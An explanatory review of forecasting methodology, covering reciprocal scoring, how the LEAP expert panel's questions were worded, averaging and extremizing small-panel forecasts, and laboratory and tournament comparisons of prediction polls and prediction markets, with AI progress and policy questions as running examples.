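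Karger and colleagues show that the serious answer is the only equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one panel member always works hard, and if everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI questions, since experts who have thought carefully about AI still disagree widely.

The study tested the method on questions that did resolve. It randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. In the first group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the second, the winners would be the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group had five winners drawn at random. Another 17 participants were superforecasters, who also competed on Brier scores.

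| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are medians, measured in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average error, and lower is better. For the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, and both did better than random prizes. When participants had to give a full range of possible values, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

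This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict capable forecasters as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for specialised AI questions, because anyone could look up the current oil price and assume that the superforecasters had done the same. The Brier group was also competing for a few top prizes. A proper score doesn't ensure honest forecasts in that kind of contest, so the comparison wasn't with the best form of ordinary scoring.

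Small groups make it riskier to report private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in a little-known language, and each member of the other group has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.5% if that group has 50 members but 59% if it has five, so with the smaller group the forecaster may do better by ignoring the article. A small specialised panel could therefore lose the kind of knowledge its organiser recruited it for.

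Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that both groups share. In the COVID-19 tournament, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters ranked the effects of 13 policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. The teams also forecast total US deaths, which could be checked. In August 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

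Those misses show that agreement between two good teams is weak evidence that either is right, but they don't show that the policy rankings were wrong. Later studies supported some of those rankings, such as the low rank of contact tracing, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

Worse, reciprocal scoring rewards people for copying an error they have noticed. In 2022, someone who gave AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold but knew that superforecasters gave it 2.3% would have scored best by answering 2.3%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

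### The LEAP question about its own panel

Predictions of other people's judgements are also easy to misreport. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. When Murphy and colleagues released their report on 10 November 2025, it presented that figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

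The average share a panellist expects can be quite different from the share they think most likely. Suppose Ben thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, he expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, he expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share he expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%. If he reports the most likely share, he will say 15%, and neither figure equals the 20% chance he gives rapid progress.

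A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected first to the choice of scenarios and then, on 20 November, to treating shares of the panel as probabilities. One of LEAP's authors replied that the wording let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, which is a fair reason to use it. The share of the panel that a person expects, on average, to choose a scenario would equal their probability for that scenario if the panel were certain to be unanimous and right. But the same author mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, so unanimity in 2030 seems unlikely.

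By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But nobody can recover the experts' own probabilities from their answers.

Later surveys worded such questions differently. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel for the probability that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute can score that answer, although it still concerns the panel's verdict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress combined. That answer is easier to interpret but harder to score, because people may disagree in 2030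 about which scenario came true. An organiser with a small panel can ask both questions, pay members for predicting the panel's verdict, and publish their own probabilities separately.

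## How should a handful of forecasts be averaged, and when does extremizing help?

Suppose an organiser asks five people whether an AI company will release a certain model before July, and they answer 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%. The mean is 72% and the median is 70%. The organiser could also average the log-odds (0.41, 0.62, 0.85, 1.10 and 2.20), which gives 1.03, or 73.8% as a probability. To extremize this forecast, the organiser multiplies 1.03 by a number above 1 before converting it to a probability.

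| Method | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Mean | 72% | 0.078 | 0.518 |
| Average in log-odds | 73.8% | 0.069 | 0.544 |
| Log-odds × 1.5 | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.681 |
| Log-odds × 2 | 88.8% | 0.013 | 0.788 |

The three averages are within 4 percentage points of each other, so the choice between them matters less here than whether to extremize. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 moves the forecast from 73.8% to 82.5%, which improves the score by 0.038 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.137 if it doesn't. This improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 78%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. With a multiplier of 2, the true probability has to be above 81%.

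### Mean, median or log-odds?

The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than its members' average score, because it equals that average minus the variance of their forecasts, whatever the outcome. Here the variance is 0.011, so if the event doesn't happen, the members score 0.529 on average and the mean scores 0.518. The log-odds average has no such guarantee and scores 0.544 in that case, worse than the members' average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves the result for the mean, but its AI forecasting system averages log-odds across five runs because that worked better in practice.

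There is also a theoretical case for averaging log-odds, which Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. When people update by Bayes' rule, their new log-odds equal their prior log-odds plus the strength of their evidence. Averaging log-odds therefore gives the forecast of someone who has seen evidence of average strength.

The methods differ more when one person is very confident. If the fifth person says 99% instead of 90%, the median stays at 70% and the mean rises to 73.8%, but the log-odds average rises to 82.0%. The log-odds average reaches 87.8% if they say 99.9%, and 100% if they say 100%, whatever the other four think. This sensitivity is useful if the fifth person has seen the release schedule, but harmful if they misread the question or want to mislead people.

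Trimming removes the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. That leaves 65%, 70% and 75%, with a mean of 70%. Removing two forecasts discards only 2% of the answers in a crowd of a hundred, but 40% in a panel of five, where one of them may be the only answer from someone who knows the answer. With five forecasters, an organiser can instead ask the outlier for their reasons.

### Why extremizing can be right

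Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing random error. It does little to combine what different people know, and extremizing is meant to make up for that.

Suppose Farah and Gabe each have a different source on whether a company has finished training a model, and each source is right 80% of the time. Both people start at 50% and both sources say yes, so each person forecasts 80%, and any average of the two forecasts is also 80%. But if the sources make independent errors, both will say yes 64% of the time when the model is finished and only 4% of the time when it isn't. The odds that it is finished are therefore 16 to 1, or about 94%. The log-odds of this forecast are twice those of 80%, so the average log-odds should be multiplied by 2.

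Now suppose Farah and Gabe read the same article. They have only one piece of evidence between them, so the combined forecast should be 80%, and a multiplier of 2 would make it much too confident. Either way, the organiser sees two forecasts of 80% and can't tell from them alone which multiplier to use.

The five forecasts are just as ambiguous. If everyone started at 50%, the right answer could be any of these:

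| What the five people know | Right forecast |
|---|---|
| All have the same evidence and make random errors in judging it | about 74% |
| All have read a report that alone justifies 70%, and each also has separate evidence | 85.5% |
| Each has entirely separate evidence | 99.4% |

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that people know they are missing information that others have, so they keep their own forecasts closer to 50%. This affects the mean, the median and the log-odds average.

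The other reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, and two people make equal and opposite errors of 1.5 in log-odds. One says 81% and the other says 99%, so their mean is only 90%. Averaging the log-odds gives 95%. With an odd number of forecasts, the median also avoids this problem.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious whenever the forecasts differ. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, in its model, slight extremizing is more likely to improve a forecast than to worsen it. Both results assume that people interpret their own evidence correctly.

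Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, cite many studies in which individuals were mostly overconfident. If Farah and Gabe had each said 94% when their own source justified only 80%, their average would have been right without extremizing. If people are overconfident and also share most of their evidence, the organiser may need to move the average toward 50% instead, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremizing.

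### Why the starting point matters

Multiplying the log-odds moves a forecast away from 50%, which is right only if people would have said 50% without their evidence. Suppose everyone starts from 10%, and Farah and Gabe each find separate evidence that triples the odds. Each forecasts 25%. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the right forecast is 50%. But multiplying the log-odds of 25% by 2 gives 10%, which is where they started.

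To avoid this, the organiser can extremize away from the starting point:

combined log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the starting probability and d is the multiplier. With a starting probability of 10% and d = 2, the formula gives the correct 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for the d that does best in the worst case, when the organiser doesn't know how people's evidence overlaps. They measured how much a method reduces the squared error of the starting estimate, as a share of the reduction possible for someone who had everybody's evidence. These are the shares they can guarantee:

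| Forecasters | One picked at random | Average | Extremized average | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |

The multiplier approaches 1.73 as the group grows. It is a compromise because the right multiplier depends on how much evidence people share. In one of the paper's examples with five people, it is 5 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical. The paper also proves that, for five people, no method that ignores the starting estimate can guarantee more than 36%.

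The guarantees require that each person's evidence adds less when more of the others' evidence is already known. That condition fails when the pieces of evidence complement each other. In the earlier example, a release required both a safety review and enough chips. Knowing one of the two facts removed a third of the avoidable squared error, and learning the other removed the remaining two thirds. Farah and Gabe each said 50%, but their combined evidence implied 100%. Extremizing their average away from the starting 25% by a factor of 1.29 gives only 57%.

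Neyman and Roughgarden's proofs are about estimates of quantities such as GDP growth. They don't cover averages of log-odds. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied their multiplier to log-odds anyway and tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These are the results when recent forecasts got more weight:

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
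|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average in log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds × 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which Sevilla knew only in hindsight. Sevilla also chose the 1.55 because it did well on the same questions. The result for Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier, which moves forecasts away from 50%, is more convincing because they derived it without these data. On 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the log-odds by a larger factor, 2.5, left the Brier score almost unchanged and worsened the logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386.

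Giving recent forecasts extra weight helped more than extremizing. The log-odds average scored 0.130 without that weighting and improved by 0.014 with it, compared with an improvement of about 0.005 from extremizing away from 50%. Most of the crowds were large, typically about 80 people, so the test provides little direct evidence about panels of five.

A small panel's combined forecast can depend heavily on the starting probability. With a multiplier of 1.53, the five forecasts combine to 83% if the starting probability is 50%, 76% if it is 70%, and 60% if it is 90%. In the last case, most of the forecasts are below 90%, so the formula counts them as evidence against the event.

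A new kind of AI question may have no past frequency to use as a starting point. AlexMennen, commenting on Sevilla's post, suggested asking well-calibrated generalists for a quick forecast without much research, then extremizing the experts' average by moving it further from the generalists' forecast. This seems to suit a small panel because generalists are easier to find than experts, but the method could fail if both groups share the same false assumption.

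### Very low probabilities

Suppose five people give chances of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% that the US government will nationalise an AI company. The mean is 3.6%, the median is 2%, and averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%. If the lowest forecast were 0.001% instead, the mean would hardly change, but the average from log-odds would fall to 0.65%. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.001% chance, so the median is probably the safest choice here.

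These forecasts are sensitive to how they are extremized. Multiplying the log-odds average by 1.5 lowers the forecast from 1.6% to 0.2%. If the right answer is 2%, this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0003, so a record of Brier scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. But someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for nationalisation would treat it as about an eighth as likely. If such events have a starting probability of 0.5%, the panel's 1.6% average is evidence for nationalisation, and extremizing away from 0.5% by a factor of 1.5 raises the forecast to 2.9%.

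### Choosing a multiplier for a small panel

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) estimates the multiplier from data. Its model assumes that each person's log-odds are the correct log-odds divided by some number, plus random error. Averaging the log-odds removes much of the random error, and multiplying the average by the same number undoes the division. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, this method beat several widely used alternatives.

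The data didn't determine the multiplier precisely. Sevilla gives the range from that study as 1.16 to 3.92. For the panel of five, the two ends of that range would give 77% and 98%.

An organiser has to estimate the multiplier from past questions of the same kind, because one question isn't enough. If an event the panel thought likely happens, the largest possible multiplier would have scored best, and if it doesn't, any extremizing would have made the score worse. To tell whether events that the panel puts at 73.8% happen 73.8% or 82.5% of the time, the organiser needs about 90 resolved questions, which makes the gap twice the standard error. AI questions need more because their results are often correlated.

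It is also easy to choose a formula that only looks good in hindsight. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a well-known comparison of Good Judgment's forecasters with other groups used an extremized formula that the researchers selected after the fact.

The past questions should also have used the same procedure. If Farah and Gabe exchange evidence in a second round, both will say 94%. Multiplying by 2 again would give 99.6%, which counts the same evidence twice. An organiser should therefore extremize only the answers people gave before any discussion. Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier for five people is about 1.5, and there is little reason to go higher without a record on similar questions. If the five have read the same reports, a multiplier close to 1 is safer.

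Shared error makes extremizing riskier. *Kairosis* (2024) points out that forecasters on Metaculus often draw on the same inconclusive data. If those data point the wrong way, extremizing moves the forecast further from the truth. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave less than a 50% chance to each of the four AI results that later happened. Multiplying their log-odds by 1.5 would have worsened their average Brier score on those questions from 0.58 to 0.69. This shows how much extremizing can hurt accuracy when a group is wrong together, though it doesn't show that extremizing is usually bad for AI questions.

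### Weighting people by their records

Giving more weight to more accurate people may improve the average only slightly. Suppose Ana typically misses the right probability by 15 percentage points and Ben by 20, and their errors are independent. The best weights are 64% for Ana and 36% for Ben, and the resulting average typically misses by 12.0 points, compared with 12.5 for equal weights.

If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best weights are 100% for Ana and zero for Ben. Equal weights would give a typical error of 16.4 points, worse than Ana alone. So the best weights depend on how similar people's errors are as well as how accurate they are. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best teams of AI forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions likewise had accurate members whose errors weren't closely correlated.

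Small differences in skill are hard to detect. If events typically have a 70% chance and people's errors are independent, the difference between Ana's and Ben's Brier scores would reach twice its standard error after roughly 700 resolved questions. A panel on AI policy might have ten questions resolve each year.

Learned weights can work well with enough data, but a new panel of five people has no long record of forecasts to learn from. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of AI forecasters could match the best forecaster in their group, using weights learned from hundreds of resolved questions. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the best forecaster, compared with 6% for a simple mean. The learned pairs also did at least as well as both of their members 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the mean. The weights didn't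 have to add up to 1, so the method could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low.

### Selecting a few top forecasters

Track records can still help an organiser identify forecasters who are much better or worse than the rest. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next, using data from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The accuracy scores in both seasons gave credit for answering more questions, so some of the correlation probably comes from people who stayed active.

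They then took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 from the people with the best records. This produced some of the clearest improvements in the study, especially when they took the mean. The median did better to begin with, perhaps because it already limits the effect of bad forecasts, and was harder to improve.

Karvetski and colleagues also used a language model to score people's written reasons on 60 features, such as whether they used past frequencies or oversimplified the problem. A person's average score correlated at 0.55 with their accuracy. Selecting people by this score improved the combined forecast, but selecting individual forecasts by the quality of their reasons helped little. An organiser could use this method to select people with no forecasting record, but would need several written explanations from each.

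Both tests started with 30 forecasts, so their results may not apply to selecting two people from a panel of five. On Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters, the five people with the best reputations did worse as a group than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more top forecasters did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but never clearly beat the whole crowd. Some of the small groups' disadvantage may come from stale forecasts, since five people update less often than a hundred.

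Sometimes one forecaster is better than any average. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people and AI models at predicting how well new ventures would do, and the best AI model beat every combination tested. But the researchers identified that model from the results, and an organiser who has to choose beforehand might choose the wrong one.

### Asking people to predict the others' answers

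To look for evidence that only some forecasters have, one can ask each forecaster to predict the others' answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews several methods that do this.

The "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. Suppose two of five people say a company will publish its model's weights and three say it won't, but on average they expected only 20% to say yes. Since 40% actually said yes, the method chooses yes. The idea is that people with inside knowledge know what everyone else believes, while the others don't expect anyone to disagree. A related method, "surprisingly confident", uses stated probabilities, and the review reports that it combined predictions significantly better.

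Palley and Soll's "pivoting" corrects for evidence that all the forecasters share. If five forecasters have all read the same report, their mean gives it too much weight relative to what each person knows privately. Suppose their mean is 72%, but on average they expected the others to say 66%. That suggests there is more private evidence for the event than they expected. A simple version of the method raises the mean by the 6-point difference, to 78%. Unlike a fixed multiplier, this adjustment can vary from question to question without any past data.

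Small panels make all of these methods noisy. In the example about model weights, if one of the two people who said yes had said no, the share saying yes would have matched the 20% the group expected, so yes would not have been more popular than expected. Another approach in the review scores people by how their answers relate to everyone else's and discards the lowest-scoring 90%, which would leave nobody on a panel of five.

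## Which mechanism was most accurate in laboratory groups?

Outside the laboratory, showing that one method is better than another can take hundreds of resolved questions. In a laboratory, researchers can invent the event and hand out all the evidence. They can then calculate the forecast someone would make after seeing everything the group saw, and measure how close each mechanism gets to it.

### Three students and a hidden coin

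Healy, Linardi and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Markets*, compared the double auction with a shared-payoff poll, a logarithmic market maker and a pari-mutuel market in groups of three. In a pari-mutuel market, which racetracks use, people buy tickets on outcomes and the holders of winning tickets share the pool. The poll beat the double auction when the information was complex. The participants were inexperienced Caltech undergraduates who earned about $35 each. Healy and colleagues' 2008 slides give the design and detailed results.

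The simpler setting used two coins. Coin X lands heads 20% of the time and coin Y 40%. The researchers picked one at random, privately showed each student two to four flips of it, and asked the group how likely another flip was to land heads. The right answer is 30% before anyone sees a flip, and it stays between 20% and 40% however many flips people see.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe see two, three and four flips, all tails. Three tails are (0.8/0.6)³ = 2.4 times as likely from X as from Y, so Ben puts the chance that the coin is X at 70%. His forecast for heads is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%. By the same reasoning, Ana forecasts 27% and Chloe 25%. All nine tails are 13 times as likely from X, so the forecast from their pooled evidence is 21%. The researchers measured each mechanism's error as its distance from this pooled forecast. A standard way to calculate that distance is to square the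 error on each outcome, add the squares and take the square root.

The harder setting used three coins in an unknown order. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%, and one of those two matched the 20% coin two-thirds of the time. Each student saw three, five or seven flips of all three coins. The group then gave a probability for each of the eight possible combinations of heads and tails. This is like forecasting which of three AI companies will release a model by June, when two of them tend to release models around the same time.

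Each group answered eight questions with one mechanism and eight with another. Four groups used each mechanism in each setting, for a total of 32 questions.

| Mechanism | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Beat the prior, two outcomes | Beat the prior, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
| Shared-payoff poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |
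| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
| Logarithmic market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 35% | 25% |

(The slides also list two-outcome errors exactly half as large, apparently on another scale, so it is safer to compare mechanisms within a column than across columns.)

With two outcomes, the double auction and the poll did about equally well. The market maker did worse than both (p = 0.09 and 0.10), but none of the differences between mechanisms was statistically significant at the 5% level.

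With eight outcomes, the poll was more accurate than the double auction (p < 0.001) and the pari-mutuel market (p = 0.001). The market maker was also more accurate than the double auction (p = 0.002). The poll's lead over the market maker could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

These p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Four groups per mechanism can't produce a p-value below 0.001 in a test of this kind, so the researchers must have counted all 32 questions as separate evidence. But each group of three students answered eight of them in a row, so one confused student could have spoiled all eight. The comparison between the double auction and the poll is more trustworthy because the same groups used both, whereas different students used the market maker.

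The last two columns show how often each mechanism beat the "informed" prior, apparently the forecast someone could calculate from the rules without seeing any flips. No mechanism beat it on even half the questions. In the two-coin setting, a person who always said 30%, whatever the evidence, would usually have done better than the group.

With eight outcomes, the evidence should have moved six of the probabilities away from their starting values. The double auction moved an average of 3.03 of the six in the right direction, about as many as random guessing would. The market maker moved 3.69 and the poll 3.97. The poll did best, but its forecasts still fell well short of reflecting everything its members had seen.

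Practice didn't help much either, since errors showed no significant trend over the eight questions.

### Why did the poll do better?

Healy and colleagues suggest that the poll did well partly because its members had no reason to mislead each other. They looked for people who moved the forecast away from the pooled answer and later moved it back, as a bluffer would. They counted 14 such people in the double auction, 12 in the pari-mutuel market, 5 with the market maker and 3 in the poll. This is only rough evidence of bluffing, because none of the students knew the pooled answer, and an honest mistake followed by a correction looks the same.

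Another explanation is the subsidy. The poll and the market maker paid out an average of 26 cents per person per question with two outcomes and 35 cents with eight, so people could gain by taking part. In the pari-mutuel market, where they could win only each other's money, nobody bet on 4 of the 32 two-outcome questions and 9 of the 32 eight-outcome ones. But in the double auction, which was also unsubsidised, people traded on every question, and everyone took part in all but 4 of the 64. That is much more trading than Milgrom and Stokey's theorem would predict. A lack of willing traders therefore doesn't explain why the double auction failed with eight outcomes.

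The slides treat limited attention as the more important explanation. With eight outcomes, three students had eight order books to watch. They made 2.6 trades a minute, compared with 5.0 when there were two outcomes, and 46% of the trades were in the two busiest contracts. The students also missed some easy profits. Three tails had a 32% chance and three heads a 5.3% chance whatever the order of the coins, so nobody needed private evidence to price those two contracts. Yet the double auction's prices for them were less accurate than any other mechanism's.

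The slides contain some evidence against this explanation, though it is plausible. If neglect caused the errors, contracts with more trades should have had more accurate prices, but in the double auction their prices were not significantly more accurate. How heavily the group concentrated on a few contracts didn't predict its accuracy either.

Averaging also protected the poll from erratic members. With two outcomes, 28 of the last reports in the poll were worse than average, but only 8 of the group forecasts were. With the market maker, the last report is the group's forecast, so all 18 bad last reports were also bad group forecasts.

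The market maker's small size may have made this worse. Under the payment rule in the slides, b was $1, so a student could move an outcome's price from 50% to 90% by risking only $1.61. The market maker also opened all eight outcomes at 12.5%, so the first traders could earn money just by correcting prices that the rules already showed were wrong.

### How far does this apply to AI questions?

A single yes-or-no question, such as whether Congress will pass a particular AI bill this year, resembles the two-coin setting, where the experiment gives no good reason to prefer the poll to a double auction. Linked questions, such as which of several companies will release a model first or in which of eight quarters a benchmark will be beaten, are closer to the eight-outcome setting, where the results favour the poll or the market maker.

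An organiser with three linked questions could also open one order book per company instead of one for each of the eight combinations. Three students can watch three order books more easily than eight. But unlike the eight-outcome forecast, separate prices wouldn't show whether the companies' releases tend to happen together.

The students all knew the coins' probabilities, so they agreed on the starting point and on what each flip meant. Specialists forecasting AI policy don't agree on either. This could hurt markets in particular, since Galanis and colleagues found that vague beliefs can stop traders from combining what they know. But many specialists would interpret evidence better than inexperienced undergraduates, so they might do worse than the prior less often.

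The experiment also couldn't show whether a shared payoff discourages research, because the researchers handed every student some evidence.

Finally, the poll used a plain average, without extremizing. When Ana, Ben and Chloe each saw only tails, their honest forecasts averaged 26%, while their pooled evidence implied 21%. Members saw the average over five rounds and could have closed such gaps themselves, but the results suggest that they often didn't.

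### Multiplying forecasts instead of averaging them

*Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) tested a much stronger formula on five groups of 8 to 13 Stanford students at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. The researchers secretly chose one of ten letters and filled an urn with three balls for that letter and one for each of the other nine. Students privately saw an average of about three draws each, and the ball went back into the urn after each draw.

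Someone who sees only one draw, an A, should give A a 25% chance. If five people each see one A, the average of their forecasts is still 25%. But because the draws are independent, five As make A 3⁵ = 243 times as likely as each of the nine other letters, so the pooled forecast is 243/(243 + 9) = 96%. The organiser can get this answer by multiplying everyone's probabilities for each letter and rescaling the results to add up to 1. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, this is the same as multiplying the average log-odds by the number of people.

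The students first traded in a call market, which collected orders for 90 seconds at a time and then matched them. On later questions, each student privately reported probabilities, and the researchers paid them by a logarithmic rule. The errors below are the expected extra logarithmic penalty compared with the pooled forecast, so zero is perfect.

| Students | 10% for every letter | Market | Best student | Reports multiplied | Multiplied with weights |
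|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 1.69 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The market's error was more than two thirds that of a forecaster who knew nothing, and the market did worse than the best student in four of the five groups. Multiplying the reports did better than the market in every group, and better than the best student in every group except the first.

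The last column weights each student's forecast based on their trading in the market stage, to correct for differences in skill and attitude to risk. The weights helped a lot in the group of 13, but that group answered only seven questions in the reporting stage. Across the other four groups, the average error was 0.36 with or without weights. An organiser could probably skip the market stage and keep most of the benefit.

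These results are less useful for choosing between polls and markets than they appear in the table. Each group traded on only three to ten questions, and the reports were about different questions. The comparison also leaves out a plain average of the reports, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from multiplying them.

Most importantly, the draws were independent, as the formula assumes. If ten people all see the same draw of A, the right forecast is still 25%, but multiplying their reports gives 99.98%. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, found that shared draws could significantly degrade the method's performance.

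To fix this, the researchers had students report their own forecast and, separately, what they thought everyone knew. Payment for the second report depended partly on how well it matched another student's. The organiser can divide each person's forecast by the shared part to isolate their private evidence, then safely multiply the results together. In groups of 9 to 11, the corrected method beat both the market and the best student.

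This correction could help with AI questions, where specialists often read the same reports, but it assumes people can tell which of their evidence is shared. A specialist will know that colleagues have read METR's latest report, but is much less likely to know whether a colleague has heard the same rumour about a delayed model.

### Is the market maker better than Healy's results suggest?

In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) tested a call market and a market maker that each covered every combination of several yes-or-no questions. They compared these with simple markets that had a separate price for each question, and with two ways of combining forecasts from isolated individuals paid by a scoring rule. Some groups had three people and three questions, which makes eight combinations, and others had six people and eight questions,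 which makes 256.

Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments had confirmed that such markets are feasible and accurate. In *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms*, Klingert and Meyer (2018) interpreted the experimental literature as slightly favouring the market maker over the double auction. They noted that this conflicts with Healy and colleagues' finding that the market maker was much less accurate in the two-outcome setting.

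The conflict looks smaller when similar settings are compared. Even the smaller groups in Ledyard and colleagues' experiment faced eight combinations. Healy and colleagues also found that the market maker beat the double auction when there were eight outcomes. The results differ mainly on two-outcome questions, where the market maker's disadvantage wasn't statistically significant. But Klingert and Meyer mention another experiment, which Ledyard described in a talk, that also disagrees with the two-outcome result.

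The work of Ledyard and colleagues is also consistent with the poll's success. Their individuals reported alone and a formula combined the answers, whereas Healy's students saw the group's average and revised their forecasts over five rounds. A market maker could be more accurate than isolated reports but less accurate than a poll that lets people learn from each other.

The order of trading may matter as well. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran several versions of a market based on Hanson's scoring rule. Markets were more accurate when people traded in a fixed sequence than when they traded whenever they liked. Whether people typed in a new probability or bought and sold contracts made no significant difference. An organiser with five specialists could therefore ask each in turn for a probability, which is also easier for people who have never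 traded.

Jian and Sami also tested the theory that people hold back when their evidence is complementary, as with Farah's news about a safety review and Gabe's about chips. In the markets with a fixed sequence, complementary evidence led to more delayed trades, and the group combined it more slowly, but there was no more bluffing. In the markets without a fixed sequence, the theory's predictions failed. Waiting therefore seems a more realistic worry than bluffing, at least among people who have just learned the rules.

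### Double auctions on a single question

The double auction performed better in other experiments. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave people different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's exact value. Prices from a continuous double auction were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of people's estimates, and more accurate than prices from a call market with sealed orders.

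Traders had only one asset to trade, so they didn't have to divide their attention. A plain average also does badly when each person holds a different part of the answer. The result is therefore good evidence against averaging people's separate estimates, but weaker evidence about a poll in which they exchange reasons before answering again.

Double auctions don't always work well with a single asset, though. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* reviews later versions of an experiment by Plott and Sunder in which markets had appeared to combine traders' private information. It lists several single-asset versions in which researchers reported substantial mispricing.

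## Which mechanism was most accurate in real forecasting projects?

The best evidence from real events comes from a tournament that was big enough to assign people to mechanisms at random.

### Polls against a double auction

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing university teams, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a double auction or to polls. They forecast 261 events over two seasons, according to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). The traders used play money and competed on earnings, while people in the polls worked alone or in teams and competed on Brier scores. Berger (2017), in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets*, adds that teams had up to 15 members and that the comparison excluded the project's superforecasters.

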